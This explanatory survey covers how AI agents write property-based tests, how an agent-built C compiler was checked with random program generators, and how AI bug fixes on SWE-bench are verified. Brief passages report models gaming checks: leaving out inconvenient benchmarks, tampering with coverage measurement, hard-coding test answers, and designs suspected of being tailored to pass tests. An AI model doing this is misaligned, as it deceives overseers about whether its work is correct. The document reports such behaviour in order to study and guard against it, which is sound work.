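The researchers ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 packages, and it produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 of these by hand. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The sample came from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the valid share among all 984 may be lower, at about 45% if none of the remaining fifth were valid. The two reviewers also disagreed fairly often before they discussed their verdicts, so deciding what counts as a bug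 was partly a matter of judgement.

The top-ranked reports were much more likely to be valid than the rest. Opus 4.1 scored every report out of 15 with a rubric based on the first review, and 21 reports got full marks. Of these, 18 were valid (86%) and 17 were also worth reporting (81%). But someone who read only those 21 would see very few of the valid reports, since there would be more than 400 even if only 45% of all the reports were valid.

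Many false alarms came from properties that sounded right but that the code was never meant to satisfy. For example, the requests library's LookupDict class is built on Python's dictionary type. The agent inferred that it should behave like a dictionary, but the maintainer had already told another user that it was not meant to.

Another false alarm came from a test that the Easter function in the dateutil library always returns a Sunday. The function can also give the date in the older Julian calendar, but Python computes weekdays using the modern calendar, so Julian Easter in 2480 came out as a Friday. The maintainers said this was intended but agreed it was confusing. The test printed in the agent's report could not have failed, because it ignored every error, including its own failed assertions.

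Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can say which property is correct. If a model has just written the program, whoever asked for it has to decide. Checking bug reports can also take far more work than generating them. In a later round, three experts reviewed each high-priority bug, for an average of one hour per bug, and the researchers dropped any bug that even one expert doubted.

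### Weak properties

A model can avoid false alarms by testing properties that are true but weak. A test that a sorting function returns a list, for instance, will hardly ever find a bug. Even a reasonable property, tested alone, can let a badly wrong function pass. A correct sort must return the same items it was given, in order. A function that turns any list of three items into 0, 1, 2 passes a test that the output is in order, and one that reverses its input passes a test that the items are unchanged.

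Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Tests*, give the example of `mark_ends`, a function that labels the first and last items in a list. They planted a bug that labels other items as last too. A model's test checked that the output had the right length and that the first item was labelled as first. Both were still true, so the test passed. A stronger property, that the output for a non-empty list has exactly two "first" or "last" labels in total, caught the bug. That property would still accept a function that put the two labels on the wrong items.

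The stronger property came from PROBE, a system that Li and colleagues built to find and close such gaps. It reads the target's code to determine which inputs are valid. It also looks for related functions whose results can be checked against each other. For example, a standard deviation should equal the square root of the variance. One AI agent then plans a property and must cite evidence for it, and another writes the test.

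If the test passes on the real function, a third agent tries to write a wrong version of the function that also passes. For a test that checks only the order of a sorted list, the wrong version could sort the list and drop the last item. PROBE runs the test on the wrong version. If it passes, the planner adds a property that rules it out, such as that the output must contain the same items as the input. The loop ends when the third agent can't produce a wrong version that passes, or after three rounds of strengthening. This resembles mutation analysis, except that the agent designs each bug to get past a particular test.

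Li and colleagues compared the systems by mutation analysis on 82 functions with 695 planted bugs, which a separate tool had generated. They also had three reviewers check 20 tests from several of the systems:

| Test writer | Planted bugs caught | Tests judged fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| PROBE with Qwen3-80B | 78.0% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 72.2% | 13 of 20 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 20 of 20 |
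| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.2% | Not reviewed |

Claude Code, a coding agent given a prompt modelled on that of Maaz and colleagues, wrote no incorrect tests in this sample but caught fewer planted bugs than PROBE. Li and colleagues suggest that its properties were correct but too general. They also limited how long it could run, so it might have done better with more time. Removing the cheating step from PROBE lowered the share of planted bugs it caught by 7.5 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

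PROBE's one incorrect test came from a vague description of `compare`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The function is documented as returning "<" if a < b, and PROBE inferred that x² should count as less than x³. But `compare` compares broad classes of growth, and all positive powers of x belong to the same class. PROBE's evidence rule could not prevent this mistake, because the documentation seemed to support the property.

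The researchers also used PROBE to look for unknown bugs in widely used Python libraries, checking each finding by hand before reporting it. Developers confirmed 45 of the 56 reported issues and fixed 32. For five of the confirmed issues, the developers changed the documentation rather than the code. A property taken from documentation can show that the code and its description disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

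### Compilers, databases and other large programs

Hypothesis can easily generate the Python values that a Python function takes, but queries for a database or whole programs for a compiler are much harder to generate. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can write tests for such software in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*. They chose two programs from each of five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that run language models. Where a test couldn't call the program directly, they supplied a small harness that ran the program and returned its output. The models had to write all the properties and generators.

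The study compared two ways of using a model to write tests. Proptest-AI, an older method, gives the model the documentation of one function and asks for properties, then for tests, but never runs the tests. The agent developed by Maaz and colleagues also reads the code, and it revises its tests after running them. With Claude Opus 5, the two methods cost about the same, but Proptest-AI wrote 6,853 tests and the agent wrote 2,352.

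The agent's tests nevertheless had higher branch coverage on seven of the ten programs, meaning they took more of the alternative paths at the programs' decision points. Proptest-AI was ahead by 5% to 9% on the other three, which were the compilers GCC and Clang and the job scheduler cronie. When both used a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent was ahead on all ten.

Most failures of the finished tests were false alarms. The researchers examined 30 distinct failures from each tool's tests and found that nine of the agent's and four of Proptest-AI's were real bugs. With such small samples, the difference could be due to chance.

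Naziri and colleagues then ran the agent's tests for 12 hours against fuzzers built for particular kinds of program. On GCC and Clang, the tests covered 73% to 79% as many branches as the leading fuzzer, MetaMut. MetaMut crashed the compilers in 23 different ways, and the agent's tests crashed them in four others. On the database PostgreSQL, the tests covered 85% as many branches as SQLancer. These coverage comparisons favour the fuzzers, which exercised each whole program while the agent's tests targeted 30 of its features. On the deep learning library PyTorch, where all the tools tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests covered 1.1 times as many branches as the fuzzer FlashFuzz and 1.4 times as many as another, Centaur.

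Fuzzers that check only for crashes can't detect most of the bugs the agent found. In a separate bug search, the researchers submitted 180 reports, 156 of which concerned wrong results rather than crashes or hangs. In one case, a text-replacement function in the database ArangoDB returned null instead of an empty string when its input was empty. The test found this by comparing the function with Python's replacement function, and the developers merged a fix the next day.

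| Outcome of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as a new bug | 65, of which 23 fixed |
| Confirmed, but a duplicate of someone else's report | 44 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| No decision yet | 68 |

The duplicates are evidence that the tests find bugs that matter to other people. The researchers counted a duplicate only if the earlier report appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned about the bug from that report. The three rejections are weaker evidence about the quality of the raw tests, because an AI agent had filtered the failures and the researchers had then read and reproduced every bug they reported.

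Some documented behaviour is hard to test because a program's output doesn't reveal it. Naziri and colleagues call this low observability, and found that it mattered most for tests that run a whole program and can check only what it prints. The manual for cronie, for example, specifies which lines of its configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it interpreted a given line. A model can therefore write the correct property and a good generator for a test that still can't show whether the property holds.

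The agent found an indirect way to test this. Cronie accepts at most 1,000 settings, so the test writes 1,000 of them and then adds the line. If cronie reports an error, it has read the line as another setting, and if it accepts the file, it has read the line as a job. The model had to know about the limit to write this test, since the property doesn't mention it.

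## A C compiler written by AI agents, tested with random programs

Random testing is unusually easy to apply to C compilers because researchers have spent years building generators of C programs, and the two leading open-source C compilers, GCC and Clang, can serve as reference implementations. When a team of AI agents produced a C compiler in February 2026, outsiders could therefore check it immediately with tools that had not been used in its development. They looked mainly for miscompilation, in which a compiler accepts a correct program but translates it into machine code that does something other than what the program specifies.

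### Sixteen agents and a reference compiler

The compiler came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a shared codebase for two weeks, without internet access. Each agent claimed a task by writing a lock file, did the work, merged its changes with the other agents' changes and started the next task. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they had written about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler is called Claude's C Compiler, or CCC.

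CCC passed 99% of the GCC torture tests, a large collection of C programs meant to be hard to compile, and did about as well on most other compiler test suites. It could build Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom. But it used GCC for one piece of Linux's start-up code, and its machine code with all optimizations on was less efficient than GCC's with all optimizations off.

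Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent will solve the wrong problem if the check on its work is faulty. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

When the agents moved on to compiling Linux, GCC became the reference compiler. A test suite contains hundreds of separate tests, so each agent can work on a different failure, but the Linux kernel is in effect a single test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini therefore wrote a harness that compiled a random minority of the kernel's files with CCC and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the problem lay outside the files CCC had compiled. If it didn't, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. With 1,000 suspect files and one bad one, halving the suspects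 each time would isolate it in about ten builds. Each agent had a different random selection of files, so they could work on different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

This was differential testing with a coarse oracle. The harness checked whether the whole kernel worked, so a miscompiled calculation would have passed if it didn't visibly break the kernel. The agents had an excellent reference implementation but no program generator, and the inputs were source files that people had already written.

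### How Csmith and YARPGen generate programs

Regehr and colleagues developed Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs and have each exposed hundreds of compiler bugs. Both have to avoid generating programs with undefined behaviour, because such programs can produce different results under two correct compilers.

Csmith, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2011, builds a program in small steps:

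1. It invents some data types and starts on a first function.
2. It picks the next piece of code, such as an assignment, a loop or a function call, from a grammar covering part of C. A table of probabilities guides the choice, and a filter rejects anything illegal at that point.
3. It picks the variables that the piece will use, or creates new ones. If the piece calls a function that doesn't exist yet, Csmith writes that function before it goes on.
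4. It checks the piece for dangers such as a pointer to a variable that no longer exists. If the check fails, it throws the piece away and tries again.
5. It finishes with code that runs the first function, combines the final values of the global variables into one number, the checksum, and prints it.

Some dangers depend on values known only when the program runs. Csmith handles these by putting checks into the program it generates. For example, it wraps arithmetic in small functions that guard against overflow and forces every array index into the permitted range.

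Csmith cannot determine in advance what checksum a program should print, so a harness has to compile the program with at least two compilers, or with two settings of one compiler, and compare the checksums. If the checksums from two compilers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a third can show which.

YARPGen avoids most of this protective code. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, explain that Csmith's checks hide patterns that a compiler's optimizer would otherwise act on, so bugs in those optimizations can go undetected. YARPGen instead tracks the value of every variable as it generates the program, which is possible because the version they describe generates no loops. When an operation would be undefined, YARPGen substitutes a similar, safe one. For example, it replaces a + b with a − b if the sum would overflow, and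 a / b with a × b if b is zero.

YARPGen tracks every value in the programs it generates, so it can also compute the checksum that a correctly compiled program must print and use it as a test oracle. Livinskii and colleagues compared compilers instead because that makes failing programs easier to shrink. Deleting a line usually changes the correct checksum, so a stored checksum would need updating at every step. Compiling the shortened program with a second compiler and running it provides the new checksum automatically.

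### From 19 failures to none

The first results appeared in an issue on CCC's GitHub page. CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

Established compilers do far better. When Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through 11 versions of GCC, the worst version miscompiled about 0.04% of them. CCC miscompiled 14% of a small sample, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%, but even 8% is about 200 times GCC's worst rate. A serious compiler can have a bad release, though. One early version of LLVM, the framework behind Clang, miscompiled 7.5% of the programs.

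The failure rates don't reveal how many bugs CCC had, because one bug can spoil many programs. Regehr (2026) set out to find the individual bugs with a simple loop:

1. Run YARPGen until CCC miscompiles a program.
2. Shrink the program with C-Vise, a tool that cuts a failing C program down to a few lines.
3. Give the short program to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, and ask it to fix the bug and add a regression test, which would fail if the bug came back.
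4. Start again.

Codex had GCC and LLVM as references but no other guidance, and Regehr does not program in Rust. After 11 fixes, YARPGen generated about 200,000 programs overnight without exposing a miscompilation. Regehr then switched to Csmith, which also found nothing in an overnight run of about 200,000 programs, though neither run proves that CCC is correct.

The Csmith result is more impressive because Regehr had found all 11 bugs with YARPGen, so Csmith's programs were held-out inputs for the repaired compiler. Their failure rate fell from about one in seven to none in 200,000. Many should still have failed if Codex had only made CCC recognise the failing YARPGen programs or patched each symptom. However, the two generators are not fully independent, because the same research group developed both and both concentrate on integer arithmetic.

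Later in March, Regehr (2026) gave a different count in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, writing that CCC had 34 miscompilation bugs "within easy reach" even after it passed the torture tests. That article refers back to the first one but doesn't break the number down, and the number doesn't match the 19 failing programs in the GitHub issue. The 34 could include bugs that the first article left out, or several faults that Codex repaired in a single change, since some of the 11 recorded changes also contain other edits. Regehr hasn't published enough to reconcile the two counts. The 11 are better documented, because each has a summary and a link to the repair.

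### One bug, from the program to the cause

Regehr printed one of the shortened programs. It comes down to these lines, and the rest of it turns `b` into a checksum and prints it:

```c
unsigned a = 3357492005;
int b;

b = a / (long)3;
```

The variable `a` is an unsigned 32-bit number, which can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The 3 is a `long`, a signed 64-bit number on the systems in question. C requires the compiler to convert `a` to a `long` before dividing. The conversion doesn't change its value, so the correct result, with the fraction dropped, is 1,119,164,001.

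Regehr doesn't say which of the 11 fixes applied to this program, but one of Codex's summaries fits it closely. Division is slow, so compilers often replace division by a constant with something faster. CCC had a fast method for 64-bit divisions that was safe only if the number to be divided would also fit into a signed 32-bit type, whose upper limit is 2,147,483,647. CCC kept track of which values were certain to fit, but it wrongly included many unsigned 32-bit values. These can exceed that limit, because a signed type uses its top bit for the sign.

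How wrong the answer is depends on the fast method:

| Method | Value of b |
|---|---|
| Convert `a` to 64 bits and divide, as C requires | 1,119,164,001 |
| Read the 32 bits of `a` as a signed number (−937,475,291) and divide | −312,491,763 |
| Use the textbook shortcut for signed 32-bit numbers | 1,119,164,002 |

The textbook shortcut multiplies a non-negative number n by (2^32 + 2)/3, which is 1,431,655,766, then divides by 2^32 and drops the fraction. Before the fraction goes, the result is

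n/3 + 2n/(3 × 2^32)

The second term is an error, which is less than 1/3 for every n that fits into a signed 32-bit type. The fractional part of n/3 is at most 2/3, so adding the error never brings the result up to the next whole number. For 3,357,492,005, the error is about 0.52 and the fractional part is about 0.67. The two add up to more than 1, so the answer is one too high.

If CCC used this form of the shortcut, the bug would be easy to miss, because it would affect only numbers of 2^31 or more that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A tester who tried 3,000,000,000, for example, would get the correct quotient, 1,000,000,000.

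### Why the test suites had missed it

To expose this bug, a test must combine an unsigned variable, a value in the upper half of that variable's range and a constant signed 64-bit divisor. Each is legal and ordinary, but few people would write a test with all three. Yang and colleagues argue that Csmith is effective partly because it generates unusual combinations of features that are too rare in fixed test suites. RISE, an industry project that continuously runs Csmith and YARPGen on GCC, reports finding bugs that GCC's own test suite does not catch.

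The agents widened the gap by changing CCC until it passed nearly all the tests, which removed most of the bugs that the tests could expose. Most of the remaining bugs were ones the tests could not expose, so the 99% pass rate was a poor indication of how many there were.

Building Linux did not help much either. A large program performs many divisions, but most of the numbers in it are small, and a slightly wrong result may never stop the program. YARPGen's programs mostly just calculate, and the checksum depends on nearly every result.

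### When a shortened program misleads

The repair loop depended on shortening the failing programs. Random programs have to be long to be effective. Yang and colleagues found the most bugs with programs of about 81 kilobytes. In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) took 98 failing Csmith programs of 37 to 297 kilobytes and usually got them below half a kilobyte. Their best tool, C-Reduce, deletes or simplifies one part of the program at a time, for example by removing an argument from a function and from every call to it. C-Vise is largely a rewrite of C-Reduce.

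C-Vise shrinks a program by editing its text, whereas Hypothesis shrinks an input by running the generator again. An edit can therefore introduce undefined behaviour that the generator had avoided. Regehr and colleagues give the example of a function that declares a variable `x`, sets it to 2 and returns x + 1. Suppose a faulty compiler produces code that returns something other than 3. If the reducer deletes the line that sets `x`, the function reads a variable with no defined value, and two compilers may well still give different results. Because the results still differ, the reducer keeps the edit. From then on it is shortening a program that has nothing to do with the original bug, and it is unlikely to get back to one that does.

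Once in Regehr's loop, Codex received a badly shortened program that contained undefined behaviour, tried to fix CCC and, in Regehr's words, went "badly wrong". CCC had no bug to fix, so an agent could make it agree with GCC only by changing a correct compiler to reproduce whatever GCC happened to do. Regehr noticed and discarded the work. An unattended loop would need a check at this point, such as a sanitizer run to reject any shortened program with undefined behaviour.

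### A few fixes away, or wrong about the basics

Regehr reads the result in two ways. The favourable one is that CCC needed only 11 repairs to look correct on the part of C that the generators cover. The agents could instead have built a compiler so closely fitted to its tests that no modest set of repairs would have made it work on other programs.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, called CCC a competent textbook implementation in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), but he thought that several design choices served to pass tests and predicted that it would not generalise well beyond them. The 19 failures support his prediction for the compiler as Anthropic released it. The two clean nights suggest that the underlying design was sounder than he feared, at least for integer arithmetic. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, looked for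 the same weakness in Axon, another compiler written entirely by a coding agent. Axon's developer had checked it on only a small set of benchmarks, but Rinard found no evidence that the agent had tailored the compiler or its later repairs to the tests.

The kind of bug looks bad for CCC. Regehr says the bugs resemble the mistakes of someone who implements C without reading the standard carefully, and he doesn't recall ever finding a similar one in GCC. According to Codex's summaries, 10 of the 11 bugs involved the width or sign of an integer. In one, CCC computed −8 for an unsigned number as if the number were signed. In another, it treated conversion to a smaller type as if it never changed the value.

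Compilers written by people have had similar bugs. Yang and colleagues found that a version of GCC heavily modified by Ubuntu miscompiled a comparison between a signed 1 and an unsigned 255, so that 1 came out greater. They also found six sign errors in CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, all in a part the proof did not yet cover. But CCC had 11 basic bugs that a single generator could find quickly.

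Seven of the 11 were in code that was meant to make programs faster but had little benefit. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) reports that CCC's code for one standard optimization, the reuse of repeated calculations, has no effect on the machine code. It also reports that CCC accepts many programs that a C compiler must reject, such as those that do arithmetic on whole data structures. Csmith and YARPGen could not have found this problem because they generate only valid programs.

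### Random testing inside the agent's loop

Regehr argues in his second article that CCC would not have had its miscompilation bugs if the agents had used Csmith and YARPGen from the start. More generally, he argues that a coding agent can't be trusted with any choice it is free to make badly, so developers should remove as many of those choices as they can by using executable oracles, which are tools an agent can run to judge its own work. Test cases are the simplest oracles, but they are weak even in large numbers. A program generator paired with a reference compiler is much stronger because it provides a practically unlimited set of tests.

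Nobody has rebuilt CCC using the generators during development, so the claim about it is untested. It is plausible because, in the repair loop, a model fixed each bug from a few lines of failing code. But Carlini reports that new features and fixes in CCC frequently broke things that had worked, so a steady supply of new failures might have slowed the agents down.

An agent may also cheat an oracle. Regehr has seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks, tamper with the measurement of test coverage and hard-code the answers to particular tests. Random programs make hard-coding much harder because the next program is unpredictable. Another defence is to combine oracles that catch opposite faults. Regehr asked Codex to write functions that work out what a compiler can safely assume about the result of an operation. One tool checked that the assumptions were always true, and another measured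 how much information they gave. A function can pass the first check by assuming nothing, or score well on the second by assuming too much, but only a good function does well on both. Codex's functions were better than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler.

Not every program has a fuzzer like Csmith, but agents can now help write one. In SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a developer describes writing a fuzzer for part of LLVM with Codex in January 2026, and finding and fixing five bugs within a few weeks. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes several developers who had their agents fuzz their software and immediately found bugs, including some they had not found by simply asking a model to look for them. These are anecdotes, though one comes from someone who had been sceptical of the method.

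More recent compiler projects have built comparison with a reference compiler into the task. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, one task is to write a C compiler in Rust. To pass, the compiler must match GCC on about 900 programs, including some that the agent never sees. These hidden programs make it harder to tailor the compiler to the tests, but a fixed set of programs still contains only the combinations of language features that somebody thought to include.

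*CompCert4Lean* (2026) had a much more detailed reference, the original CompCert compiler, which agents translated into the language Lean in six weeks. The researchers compared the two compilers' internal versions of each test program after every stage, as well as the final output. They also planted bugs in the new compiler, and the comparison caught every one at the stage where it arose. Two of the 37 differences in output came from undefined behaviour, and the other 35 came from combining code from two compilers that pass data structures to functions in different ways.

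Regehr also lists qualities that have no good executable oracle. These include a program's overall design, how easy it is to maintain, and whether it is needlessly complex. An agent once gave Regehr an elaborate mechanism for coordinating parallel tasks in a program that runs only one task at a time. People still have to judge the polish of a user interface. Security is only partly testable, because a fuzzer can find a crash but may not detect that a program misuses a cryptographic library. Regehr concludes that code from current agents is generally unsuitable wherever these qualities matter, however many tests it passes.

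## AI bug fixes compared with the developers' own fixes

Few programs have a reference implementation like GCC to test them against. But when developers have already fixed a bug, their repaired program can serve as the reference for any other fix. Researchers have used this to check AI-written fixes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI system receives the project's code from before the fix and the issue, which is the report of the bug or missing feature. It must then produce a patch, a set of changes to the code.

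SWE-bench accepts a patch if it passes selected tests from the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. It does not use the rest of the project's tests. At least one of the selected tests fails on the old code and passes with the developers' patch, which shows that it detects the problem. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that a patch doesn't break something that worked. Most of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024 after 93 software developers had screened the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

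### How PatchDiff looks for a divergence

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from the AI systems CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They first ran each project's complete test suite, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' patch passed. One of these, CodeStory's patch for the web framework Django, had to encode session data in an older format. It failed a test of Django's existing decoder for that format, apparently because the decoder couldn't read what the patch wrote.

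To find errors that no existing test catches, the researchers built PatchDiff, which applies differential testing to pairs of patches:

1. It skips any patch that matches the developers' patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests on both patched versions and records call traces, the chains of function calls that lead from a test to a function that either patch changed. The first function in each chain that belongs to the program itself becomes a target. Developers test these functions directly, so they usually have definite expectations about them.
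3. It keeps at most ten targets, choosing those with the shortest chains, because a short chain makes it easier to work out how the patch affects the target.
4. It gives an AI model, GPT-4o mini, both patches, the target and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The model makes ten attempts per target. If tests in an attempt fail with both patches, the model gets up to two chances to repair them.
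5. It discards tests that enter the program through any function other than a target, and runs the rest 20 times on each version. It keeps a test only if all 20 runs pass on one version and at least one run fails on the other.

The 20 runs remove many flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, but not all of them. A test that fails at random in 3.4% of runs has an even chance of passing 20 times in a row. The chance that it passes all 20 runs on one version and fails at least one on the other is therefore 2 × ½ × ½, so half of such tests would survive. Requiring all 20 runs to fail on the other version would remove nearly all of them. However, Wang and colleagues did not trace any of the divergences they later inspected to a flaky test.

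PatchDiff found a divergence for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of those, 215 had passed all the developers' tests and 45 had failed. PatchDiff missed the other 23 of the 68 patches that failed, about a third, so a patch it doesn't flag may still be faulty.

### Wrong, correct or uncertain

A divergence doesn't show which of the two patches is wrong, or whether either is. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain.

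One of the wrong patches was for the mathematics library SymPy, which refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also refused ordinary points such as (1, 2). The fault lay in the expression `im(a)`, the imaginary part of a coordinate. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves that expression uncalculated, and Python treats it as true even when its value is zero. The two patches changed the check in different ways, shown here in simplified form:

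| Patch | SymPy rejects a coordinate `a` if |
|---|---|
| CodeStory's | `evaluate and im(a)` |
| The developers' | `im(a).is_zero is False` |

The developers' patch checks whether a coordinate's imaginary part is known to differ from zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. Both accept (1, 2), but CodeStory's patch also accepted (i, 1) when PatchDiff tested that point with evaluation off. This is clearly wrong because SymPy had always prohibited such points and the issue didn't ask for that to change.

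Half of the 22 wrong patches were regressions like this one, which fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Six fixed only part of the problem. In eight of the 22, the error was in an extra change that the developers had not made, so such additions deserve a closer look in review.

Two of the four correct patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue. For the other two, the test used an invalid input for which the program has no defined behaviour. A test of the run-length decoder could raise a false alarm of the same kind. Two correct decoders might reject the malformed input "7" with different error messages, and a test that required one of those messages would fail the other decoder.

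A patch for the plotting library Matplotlib shows why most verdicts were uncertain. In the issue, saving a figure with Python's pickle module failed because pickle could not store the figure's canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out when saving and sets it to None, Python's empty value, when the figure is loaded. Wang and colleagues call this common practice. With the developers' patch, the program looks up the canvas whenever it needs it, so the canvas is still available after loading. Both patches stop the error, and the issue doesn't mention whether a loaded figure should have a canvas.

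Eleven of the 22 wrong patches had failed the developers' tests. The other 11 were among the 66 patches in the sample that had passed, so one in six of those was clearly wrong. The researchers estimate that 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, which would inflate the systems' scores by about six percentage points. That estimate counts none of the uncertain patches as wrong, and counting all of them would raise it to about 31%.

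The uncertain patches can also leave it unclear which of two systems is better. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) calls a comparison open if resolving the uncertain patches could change the winner or produce a tie. After excluding patches that failed the developers' tests, CodeStory solved 285 tasks and LearnByInteract 278. PatchDiff flagged 74 of CodeStory's remaining patches and 81 of LearnByInteract's, so CodeStory's lead of seven is open. More testing may not settle such a comparison, because a patch that passes every test can still be wrong.

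### Why the developers' patch is not a specification

An issue usually describes what is wrong and leaves many details of the repair to whoever writes it. The developers had to choose something for each detail, and their patch records those choices without showing which of them mattered. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, divide the behaviour that the developers' patch has but the benchmark's tests don't check into three parts:

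| Kind of behaviour | Must another patch match it? |
|---|---|
| Stated in the task | Yes |
| Implied by the task | Yes, if a reader could have inferred it |
| Incidental to the developers' patch | No |

Most of the problems come from behaviour that the task implies but doesn't state. In one example, a program must accept an output format and a file name separated by a colon. The reference patch splits the text only at the first colon, so the file name can contain colons too. The task doesn't mention such names, and many AI patches don't support them. People could reasonably disagree about whether those patches are wrong.

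PatchDiff can't distinguish the three kinds, because its tests start from a difference between the patches rather than from the issue. Its repair step also changes a test's expected values to match the output of the developers' patch.

That output can itself be wrong. In another SymPy issue, a function that writes Python code left out the comma Python needs after the only item in a tuple, as in `(1,)`. The developers' patch adds a comma to every tuple, so an empty one becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The AI patch, from LearnByInteract, adds no comma to an empty tuple. PatchDiff flagged the difference, but the AI patch is better here.

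The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports on a study by the research organisation METR, in which four maintainers reviewed patches without knowing who had written them. They approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had already accepted.

In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a November 2026 audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, Wu, Feng and colleagues recommend further inspection when a patch behaves differently from the developers' fix. The difference is strong evidence of an error only if the input is valid and the expected result follows from the requirement. Inspection can settle many more cases than it did for PatchDiff. In an older study of Java fixes that they discuss, generated tests contradicted 16 of 257 patches previously labelled correct, and inspection found that ten of those labels were wrong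 and the other six contradictions were false alarms.

### Tests that can be reused, and tests without a reference

PatchDiff has to write new tests for every patch. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) strengthens SWE-bench itself by adding tests to each task, which can then check any patch. GPT-4o writes these tests after reading the issue, the code and the existing tests. If an AI patch and the developers' patch get different results on the new tests, two of the researchers examine the case and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

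One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data in its inputs x and y. The original test had missing values in both, while an added test had them only in x. IBM's AI system had written a patch that removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed the added one.

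Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. AI systems had produced 584 accepted patches for those tasks, and the new tests showed 92 of them to be wrong.

They also found faults in the harness. SWE-bench uses a parser to identify which tests passed from the printed output of a test run, and the parser often misread test names. For example, when the entry for one Django test ran over two lines, the parser recorded the test's name as "Regression for #9362". Such errors affected 271 of the 500 tasks. After repairing the parser, the researchers found 79 accepted patches that should have failed. Two of these had already been counted, so the total rose to 169. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard.

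Harness errors can also cause correct patches to be recorded as failures. Nafis examined archived results for Java bugs and selected the AI patches that were identical to the developers' fixes and so must pass. On bugs where GPT-4 and another model had both produced such patches, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's as failures but only 2.5% of the other model's.

Reusable tests seem to catch less than the other checks. UTBoost's corrections lowered OpenHands' score from 53.0% to 51.8%, a loss of six of its 265 accepted patches. Running all the developers' tests on the same 265 patches had exposed 19 wrong ones, and PatchDiff had flagged 72. A test written for the issue in general may miss a mistake that only one patch makes.

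Neither PatchDiff nor UTBoost can help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet, which is when people most need to judge an AI patch. Further fuzzing can still check a repair of a memory-safety bug, because a crash is wrong however the developers would have fixed the bug. For other bugs, *AutoCodeSherpa* (Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury, 2025) derives a property from the issue.

AutoCodeSherpa first has a model list several inputs that should trigger the bug, with the expected output for each. The model then generalises them into a property-based test, which must fail on the faulty program. If some inputs fail for an unrelated reason, the model revises the test. If others pass, it narrows the generator until every generated input triggers the bug. In one issue, SymPy returned the expression f(g(2)) unchanged when the user asked for its numerical value, which should have been 16. The resulting test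 checks that SymPy returns a number for every integer in a range. A patch that still fails on any generated input is rejected.

Kang and colleagues tried this on 396 patches from an AI system called SpecRover, and compared it with reproduction tests written by SpecRover itself and by OpenHands:

| Source of the test | Wrong patches rejected, of 245 | Correct patches rejected, of 151 |
|---|---|---|
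| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 | 19 |
| OpenHands | 47 | 15 |
| SpecRover | 29 | 4 |

AutoCodeSherpa rejected 43% of the wrong patches and 13% of the correct ones. Its rejections are less reliable when fewer of the patches are wrong. Most patches in this sample were wrong, because it included patches that SWE-bench's own tests reject, so 85% of AutoCodeSherpa's rejections were right. If it had the same error rates on Wang and colleagues' 877 accepted patches, with 11% of them wrong, it would reject about 41 wrong patches and 98 correct ones.

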